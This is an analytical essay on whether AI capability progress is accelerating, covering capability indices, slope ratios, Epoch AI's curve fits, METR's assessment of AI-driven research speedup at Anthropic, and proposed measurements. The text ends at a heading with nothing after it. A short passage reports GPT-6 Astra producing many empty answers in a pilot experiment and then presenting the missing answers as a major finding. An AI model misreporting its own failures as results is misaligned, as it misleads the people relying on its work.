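If AI has begun to speed up its own development, models should be improving faster than they used to. Analysts look for this by plotting each model's capability against its release date and checking whether the line gets steeper. They need a scale that covers several years of models, but no single benchmark stays useful for that long.

### How a capability index works

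Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one long scale. The method, item response theory, comes from the testing of people. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the difficulty of the question:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. If a is 1, a model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. For the ECI, Epoch AI applies the same curve to a model's score on a whole benchmark.

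A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. If models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, A and C can still be compared through B. The zero point and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

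Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal data, so a model's AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable.

An index mainly reflects whatever most of its benchmarks test. In an invented example, an index has ten equally difficult benchmarks, with a equal to 1 and ten index points to each unit of ability. The old model scores 50% on every benchmark, while the new one scores 75% on the coding benchmarks and 50% on the others. The table shows how much the index rises for different numbers of coding benchmarks.

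| Coding benchmarks out of ten | Average score of the new model | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 62.5% | 5.1 points |
| 8 | 70% | 8.5 points |

The new model is the same in every row and has improved only at coding. A reader who saw only the last result would think it had become much more capable in general. Real gains are rarely this narrow, because a model that improves in one field usually improves in others too. But if progress in coding sped up while progress in everything else kept its old pace, an index with many coding tests would still rise faster.

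Separate indices for each field can help to distinguish faster progress in coding from faster progress overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software engineering, so Astra's overall lead didn't come from coding. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's Claude had scored higher on software engineering than on the general index. These comparisons are relative to other models, so no model would stand out if every company's models improved faster at coding.

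### The slope ratio and what can distort it

The slope ratio is the rate at which an index rises after a chosen date, divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before. To calculate it, Anthropic keeps the best configuration of each of its models and drops any model that didn't beat its predecessors. It then fits one line to the models before the chosen date and another to those after it.

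The result can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the break and which model comes last. The ratios below, calculated from Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026, illustrate this. They compare Anthropic's average rate of improvement from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to the break with its average rate from the break to the last model. This method is simpler than fitting lines but has the same weaknesses.

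| Break | Last model: Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | Last model: Fable 5 (9 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Anthropic released the last two models twelve days apart. An analyst who placed the trend break at Opus 4.6 would have found a sharp slowdown at the end of May and a clear acceleration in the second week of June. One good or bad model can change the result this much because so few models set records. Even the ECI trend for the whole industry since late 2024 is based on only 13 record-setting models.

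A company's release schedule affects the ratio too. If a model scores eight points above its predecessor and comes out two months after it, the rate is 48 points a year. If the company holds it back for another four months, the rate is 16. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the public trend lags behind the internal one by an amount that can change. If the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it shrank from six months to three over the course of a year, the public would see fifteen months of progress in twelve. The slope would rise by a quarter without any increase in the pace of work.

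Easy tests make ability estimates least certain for the newest models. Near the top of the logistic curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. When a = 1, a rise from 97% to 99% reflects a larger gain in ability than a rise from 50% to 73%. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change a top model's estimated ability. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were close to its level, which made the model's position on the scale uncertain.

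Even a perfect set of tests wouldn't give the index a fixed unit like a degree of temperature, because the size of an index point depends on the assumed shape of the curve. That assumption makes a rise from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but stretch part of the scale. If it doubled the length of the upper part, a perfectly steady trend would have a slope ratio of 2.

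METR's time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. Each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, but in hours it adds as much as all the progress before it. Neither scale is the one true measure, so an analyst who wants to know whether AI is improving "twice as fast" has to specify which scale they are using.

People also write new benchmarks as models improve, to tell the latest ones apart, so the upper part of the ECI scale rests on different tests from the lower part. If scores rise with ability differently on the newer tests, the trend line can bend even if models keep improving at the same rate. This casts the most doubt on exact ratios, and less on a finding that a model departed sharply from a trend that had held for years on the same scale, particularly if other measures, made in different ways, bend at the same time.

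### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four such measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line whose slope changes once, on whichever date fits best. The other five grew steeper at different rates, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

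A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the data up to an early date (June 2024 for the ECI), predicted the later scores, and measured the errors. Then it added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rely mainly on errors in the six months after each cutoff. To see whether the result depended on a single model, it also left out observations and checked whether a different curve then predicted best.

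On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across those three, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The finding held when Epoch AI counted only major numbered releases, and when it filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. The analysis is therefore much stronger evidence for an acceleration than for any particular growth rate, and it doesn't show whether the new pace is steady or still increasing.

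Epoch AI dates the change to the first reasoning models because separating reasoning from non-reasoning models predicts later scores well. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line also starts nearly five points higher, a gain that would have taken non-reasoning models about nine months.

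"Reasoning" may be only a label for what changed, though. In the same few months, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning and used more computing power for each answer. Any of these changes could have produced the bend, and we can't tell from the release dates which one did. This first acceleration is also poor evidence that AI was already speeding up research, because programmers were getting little measurable help from AI in late 2024.

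The three measures that accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. WeirdML V2 also tests coding, but a single straight line predicted its results best, so the acceleration may not cover all of coding. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, whereas recent training has concentrated on models that use tools and try again many times. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

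### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Because of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for a second acceleration, placing the break in the trend at each of the three previous record-setting models in turn. With the break at Opus 4.5, the AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Only two months and one new model come after the Opus 4.6 break, so the higher ratio mostly reflects how soon Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6.

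Anthropic tested whether the bend came from its method. It removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, in case every new model looked like a break from the trend when it first appeared. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot between versions of the analysis. Anthropic was least sure about which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it already tracked, which reflect what it wants its models to be good at.

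Opus 4.7 came out nine days later. In that model's system card, Anthropic drew a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

This return to the earlier trend makes it less likely that all of Anthropic's models had started to improve faster. But it doesn't show that the Mythos result was a mistake, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a less capable line of models and wasn't meant to match Mythos. The slope ratio can't settle the matter because it counts only models that set records, so it registers the jump but leaves out Opus 4.7, which didn't set one.

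Epoch AI's September data contain no ECI score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to only a limited group. Epoch AI did combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks using a method similar to the ECI's, and found a major advance in writing exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of software flaws. This confirms a large gain, but in a field that depends on coding.

In the public data, Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 on the ECI in April, about four points below the trend for the industry's best models. In June, Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5, only half a point above that trend. Anthropic's own trend had become steeper, but partly because the company was catching up with OpenAI. One company's slope ratio can rise this way while the frontier advances at its usual speed.

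### The frontier in late 2026

For the rest of the summer, no model beat Fable 5 in Epoch AI's data. By 1 September the record was almost three points below the trend line, a gap that someone looking for a slowdown could have cited as evidence. With Lee's figure of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the frontier was then close to the trend again.

The next two models went well beyond it. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, a record score of 174. The trend that Epoch AI had calculated in September predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval for a single new model of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. About a week after that brief, Hong reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's score.

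Part of that lead may come from changes to the scale. The November newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than Lee had reported, presumably because Epoch AI had added results and refitted the index. If the same changes raised Fable 5.2's score by three points, correcting for them would cut its lead over the September trend from six points to three, well inside the expected range. A fair test would refit both the old trend and the new models on the same version of the index.

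The longer period does make Anthropic's slope ratio steadier. Extending the earlier calculation to Fable 5.2 gives a ratio of about 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 1.7 with the break at Opus 4.6. Subtracting three points for the possible change of scale lowers these to 1.6 and 1.4. All four ratios are above 1 and much closer together than the results from May and June. The highest matches METR's November estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks. For the industry, two record models in the same month suggest a second acceleration but are too few to establish one. Their scores also come from many of the same tests, so an error in those tests would raise both.

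### Evidence from outside coding

To show that progress has sped up broadly, an analyst would need tests in other fields that are graded by human judgment, with enough results from older models to compare the rates of progress before and after. Many such tests now exist, but very few have enough results from older models.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better candidates for detecting a faster trend. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were unfinished or below a professional standard, which an automatic test of a single feature might have missed. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Fable 5.2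 had reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% each.

Going from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is a very large gain on work that has no simple answer key. On the logistic scale, it is as large as going from 50% to about 96%. The gain is strong evidence that models have improved at more than repairing code. The results can't show when the improvement sped up, because they begin in late 2025 and 2023 models would probably have scored close to zero. The overall percentage also doesn't show differences between fields. If most of the gain came from projects that an agent can complete by writing code, such as data analysis, it would be weaker evidence of broad improvement than an equal gain in design or video.

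Epoch AI has run smaller but stricter tests using tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). No model has met the standard for an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

The failures had little to do with writing code. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

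The scoring can also hide progress, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing the task lowers the average for the newest models, even though it showed one of the clearest gains. To measure a trend, an analyst has to keep the old tasks in the set or report how many were removed.

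Broader collections of tests are also appearing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite weak results in software engineering, which would be hard to explain if only coding were improving. Anthropic's examples for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 extend further, to three working electronic devices and two open problems in the physics of black holes. Each is impressive, but companies choose such examples because they succeeded, and there is no earlier success rate to compare them with.

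Evaluators could fill in the missing history by running older models on the new tests. If GDPx or the Remote Labor Index had scores for a dozen models released since 2023, an analyst could fit Epoch AI's eight curves to them and see whether a straight line still predicted best. The tests would need some easier tasks so that the oldest models didn't all score zero, and graders would have to judge old and new work together without knowing which model produced it. A bend at the same date as in the coding scores would be good evidence of a general acceleration, while a straight line would suggest that the faster trend was mainly in skills that developers can check automatically.

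## Finding the cause of a faster trend

When a capability index starts to rise faster, AI help with research is only one possible reason. The company may have bought more chips, hired more people, adopted a method that a rival already used, or trained its models on tasks like those in the tests. The cause matters for forecasts because AI help can lead to better AI, which can then help more, while a company can make some of the other changes only once.

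### What each cause predicts

A factor can explain why a trend got faster only if the factor itself started growing faster. Suppose a company has doubled its research staff every year since 2023. That growth already contributed to the old trend, so another doubling would continue the trend at the same rate, and only faster hiring would speed it up. The same is true of training compute. A company may have far more chips than last year because it kept adding them at its usual rate, which would help explain the old trend but not the speedup.

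| Possible cause | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | Methods improve faster with the same staff and chips, some time after employees get a better model |
| Faster growth in training compute | Training runs grow faster than before, and models trained with equal compute show no extra gain |
| A one-off jump in model size | Scores step up once, then rise at the old rate |
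| Scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base | Gains are largest on tasks a computer can check, and slow once this training takes up much of the compute |
| More staff | Hiring speeds up before the trend does |
| Catching up with rivals | One company's trend steepens more than the industry's, and the extra gains shrink as it draws level |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores on familiar tests rise faster than scores on new or private ones |

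Compute for reinforcement learning can grow very fast for a while because companies started with so little. A developer that gives it 1% of training compute can increase that tenfold and still have 90% left for everything else. Once the share reaches half, it can at most double, and after that reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, used this limit to predict that time horizons, which were growing about tenfold a year, would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027.

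The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year. Either reinforcement learning had room left to grow, or another cause took over as that room ran out. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still come true.

The industry's trend can steepen even if no company speeds up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Progress at the capability frontier can speed up in the same way when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead. Analysts therefore need to examine each company's trend separately before they look for a cause.

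### Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic argued in the model's system card that AI had not caused the jump, and attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had received no significant help from the earlier, weaker models available at the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence, but said the research was too sensitive to describe publicly.

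Anthropic also argued that AI gave its researchers only about a tenth of the uplift needed to double overall progress. It followed up on some employees' claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed.

Interviews are better at establishing who had an idea than how long it would have taken to find without AI. Suppose the idea that worked was the twenty-fifth on a researcher's list. A researcher who tests ten ideas a month reaches it in the third month. If AI writes the code and the pace rises to thirty a month, the researcher reaches it within the first. The researcher can truthfully say that the idea was human and that AI only did routine work, even though AI brought the result weeks earlier. But programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so we shouldn't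 dismiss researchers who report little help.

Even if Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview, its argument gave little evidence about later models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that if AI had contributed little because the earlier models were weak, a stronger model should speed up the work more. After a single human advance, scores would jump once and then continue rising at the old rate, whereas growing help from AI would keep the trend steep after Mythos Preview.

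Later results mostly support Greenblatt's prediction, but only if we include models that Anthropic didn't release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Greenblatt underestimated the effect, since according to Mowshowitz he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

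A jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's published graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay moved the start of the faster slope to ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it. These are informal fits to a few points with wide margins of error, but they suggest that even allowing for a one-off jump, the slope may have risen by more than half.

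Scores for Opus models, which are smaller than Mythos models, rose even faster, by about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained the smaller models on the larger ones' outputs, a method called distillation. Distillation would let Opus catch up quickly, but once it had, it couldn't keep improving faster than Mythos for long. An analyst who measured only Opus could therefore mistake its temporary catch-up with Mythos for a lasting acceleration.

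### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better evidence than outsiders could get from public scores. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal records from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

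The records also covered the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. But METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. That way, a change in how long Anthropic waited before a public release wouldn't look like a change in the pace of research.

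METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The public part of its evidence is that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

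Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, is well below the confidence interval, so the statistical margin of error understates the uncertainty.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 could exaggerate the acceleration and 1.4 deserves more weight. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would be a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress and 1.9 deserves more weight.

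METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It had seen Anthropic's internal records, so it didn't have to rely on outsiders' guesses about how many chips the company used. Training compute may still have grown a great deal, as long as it grew no faster than before. The remaining possible causes are better methods, better data and other changes in how Anthropic uses its compute.

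METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. So Anthropic may have been right in April that people produced the Mythos Preview jump, even if AI had become the main reason for the faster pace by October.

METR found that models couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, so the estimate doesn't imply that AI was running Anthropic's research. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. Before then, models can speed up progress by writing code, testing ideas and analysing results for people who still direct the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious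 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR was allowed to disclose whether information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers advance faster.

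To check AI's share of the acceleration, an outsider would need the missing material, which includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the bend in the AECI, but METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are almost entirely hidden, as Cotra points out. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would let others test METR's judgment, but they might still be unable to settle how much of the acceleration came from AI.

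In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. That statement was defensible, but it didn't show how close the company's private estimate was to 2. Brinsa reports that the private analysis had a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

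METR disclosed two other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Both are reasons to want a second team to see the same records, though neither shows that the estimate is wrong. The case for a second team is stronger because METR's central judgment on the cause is a guess.

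### Whether experiment compute deserves part of the credit

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli argues that experiment compute may explain much of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them three times as many chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling productivity alone would make methods improve 3^0.55 (about 1.83) times as fast, and tripling the chips alone would make them improve 3^0.45 (about 1.64) times as fast. Tripling both would make methods improve three times as fast.

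On this calculation, AI deserves 55% of the joint credit and experiment compute 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli applied that split to METR's 80%, which reduced AI's share to 44%, attributed 36% to experiment compute, and left the remaining 20% still unexplained. Comments from Anthropic's researchers lend some support to this account. One said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said the bottleneck was now ideas and compute rather than code.

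Tadepalli inferred the rise in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, not from records of what Anthropic did. He also assumed that each additional chip cost the same. If extra chips became more expensive, Anthropic would have bought fewer and AI would deserve more of the credit. But Barlark reports that AI's share of the joint credit would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

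The two shares also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, it would have had no reason to buy them without AI, and METR's 80% could be a fair estimate of how much of the acceleration would disappear without AI. Tadepalli's 44% is a better guide to what AI would have achieved if experiment compute had followed its earlier trend. A government considering limits on experiment compute would need the 44% figure.

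The table combines these shares with different slope ratios. The speedup due to AI is the extra speed multiplied by AI's share. The last column gives the researcher uplift that speedup would require under Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute held fixed.

| Slope ratio | AI's share of the extra speed | Overall speedup due to AI | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 | 2.0 |
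| 1.9 | 44% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.44 | 8.1 |

The first two rows require no more uplift than the roughly 2.5 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output in July. The third requires close to the fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview. So METR's main estimate doesn't require an implausible change in how much AI helps researchers, especially since Anthropic's models improved between July and October. The fourth row would require much more uplift.

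Cotra uses different weights and finds that doubling overall progress would require a higher uplift, between 4 and 9. She raises this to about 10 because several months of faster research would already have used up the easier improvements. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports have been unreliable before, and 12 is far above anything researchers have measured in a trial.

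### The strongest rival explanations

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, responded to METR's report with a different explanation. OpenAI's reasoning models accounted for the industry's acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's trend didn't bend until late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to coding agents, because they weren't good enough then.

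This account fits the public dates well and is consistent with METR's view that other factors influenced the late-2025 acceleration. Showing that Anthropic has stayed on the faster trend wouldn't refute it. OpenAI stayed on its own faster trend after 2024, and Anthropic could do the same if it had only adopted the same training methods later.

A better test is whether OpenAI's models have accelerated a second time. OpenAI uses coding agents heavily in its own research, so if such agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, they should be speeding up OpenAI too. nostalgebraist points out that the frontier has not accelerated a second time, to four times its original pace, and the record scores of November 2026 are too few to show otherwise. If OpenAI's slope stays the same through several more releases, the case that AI assistance is a general cause of acceleration will weaken.

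Hiring may also have caused the faster trend. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 50% to 100% a year. Even growth that fast would explain the faster trend only if hiring had recently sped up or the new recruits were unusually good. Cotra assumes instead that the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate. METR saw the headcount data, so the company could settle this disagreement without revealing anything about its methods.

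One researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, so we know only that it was described as a non-AI factor. It could have been hiring, new data, a particular discovery or something else. One person's opinion shouldn't outweigh METR's assessment, but it shows that people with inside knowledge disagreed about the cause.

METR also considered errors in the trend itself. Progress between March 2024 and October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Models now solve most questions in many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the newest scores are less reliable. The index covers well-specified tasks, so even a correct slope ratio may not apply to research judgement or other work. But METR thought the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if AI was closer to automating research than it appeared.

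The easiest way to test for tuning to benchmarks would be to use tasks that developers have never seen. If Anthropic's scores on new private tests rise as quickly as the AECI, tuning can't explain much of the bend. dprkay notes a subtler problem. People design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which may tend to produce straight lines on an index. In that case, the index could hide a gradual acceleration or make one look like a sudden bend.

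### Five measurements that would narrow the choice

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five of them are especially useful for finding the cause of a faster trend.

The most direct method is a trial that compares people working with AI, people working without it, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. The gap between the first two groups shows how much AI helps, and the third group's results show how much still depends on people. The organisers have to decide in advance how people and AI may work together, and report how skilled the participants are, because experts and beginners may gain different amounts. To test Tadepalli's argument, the trial could also vary the amount of compute available for experiments. If researchers with AI do much better only when they get extra compute,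 AI and compute are joint causes, and a single percentage won't describe AI's contribution well.

Such trials are expensive, and their results may not apply to research that takes months. Trials from different years are also hard to compare because the participants differ, so a company should keep some tasks and participants the same when it tests a new model. Otherwise it may mistake a difference between two groups of people for a change in AI.

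Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether AI had changed the work. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with automatic time-tracking software, with protections for privacy. If AI assistance caused the acceleration, researchers should spend less time on work that AI now does and more on whatever still limits progress, which might be choosing ideas, reviewing AI's output or waiting for experiments. If how they spent their time hardly changed while progress doubled, we should look harder at chips, data and hiring as possible causes. The records have to begin before a new model arrives, because people are poor at remembering how they spent their time a year ago.

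Data on compute distribution, the share of chips that goes to each activity, would do the most to settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli, because it would show whether experiment compute grew faster than before. It would also show how much compute went to reinforcement learning and whether that share could still grow. A rising share for running AI models internally would be a sign of automation, but would not prove that the models were doing useful research. METR and Anthropic had planned to examine how compute was split between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

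Headcount should include seniority and some measure of performance, because ten experienced researchers may contribute more than fifty new ones. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating performance from salaries or the compute each person controls. AI assistance is a more likely cause of an acceleration that happened without faster hiring than of one that followed a burst of hiring. If the best researchers pulled further ahead of everyone else after getting AI tools, that would also suggest AI was changing the work. But the company might also be giving its best people more chips, so assessors should consider headcount together with how compute is distributed.

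The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. A rising share can mean that AI is replacing human labour, but it can also mean that a company is buying chips for a larger training run. If a company spends $400 million on staff and $600 million on compute, its capital share is 60%. Doubling its compute spending for a larger training run would raise the share to 75% without any automation. The capital share is therefore the weakest of the five measures when used alone. It is also one of the easiest to collect, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive it confidentially, perhaps combined into a total for the industry.

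Staff surveys take even less effort, but they are poor evidence about causes. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used one in its February risk report and found a small sample, coarse answer options and problems with the framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, so even an accurate survey about full automation could have missed the speedup.

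### Audits of improvements and staggered access

An audit could trace the acceleration to the individual improvements that produced it. Reviewers would list the main changes in methods and data behind a new model, measure how much compute each one saved, and use work records to identify who or what contributed to each. If three changes each halved the compute needed and AI had found one of them, reviewers could credit AI with a third of the gain. Repeating the audit for models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 would show whether AI's share rose before or after the trend sped up.

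The auditors would also have to estimate how much later each improvement would have arrived without AI. A model that wrote the code for a human idea might have saved two days or two months. The auditors could compare the work with similar projects from before AI tools and count how many failed ideas the team tested first. They should choose the improvements before they know how much AI contributed, so that they don't favor impressive examples of AI research over ordinary human work. Anthropic's experience in April, when early claims about Mythos Preview shrank under examination, is a good reason to have people outside the project do the review.

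Staggering access to a new model would give the clearest evidence of its effect. When the model is ready for internal use, the company would give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams immediately and to the other half six weeks later. Both groups would keep their existing tools, staff and compute budgets. Company-wide changes, such as a larger training run, would affect both groups, so a difference in how quickly they improved methods would suggest that the new model was the cause.

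The company could first run the experiment with fixed compute budgets, then repeat it with another model and let teams request more chips. The first version would measure what the model adds by itself, and the second would also include the effect of the extra experiments the model leads people to run. METR's and Tadepalli's estimates divide that effect differently.

One round would probably be too small. Suppose there are twenty teams, and the amount each achieves in six weeks typically differs from the average by 50%. Comparing ten teams with ten others gives a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a real gain of 20% could easily go unnoticed. Combining four rounds would cut the standard error to about 11 points. Teams also share their discoveries, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. Improvements to the earliest stage of training may take months to show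 up in a finished model, so the company would have to keep following both groups' ideas after everyone had access.

Each round compares a new model with the previous one, so it can show whether each new model speeds up research more than the last, but not how much AI has contributed in total since 2024. Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse, since half of their researchers would have to wait for a better tool. Limiting a six-week delay to the teams that rely on the tool least would slow the company down less, but it would provide the least evidence about the teams where AI matters most.

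## Forecasts built on coding trends

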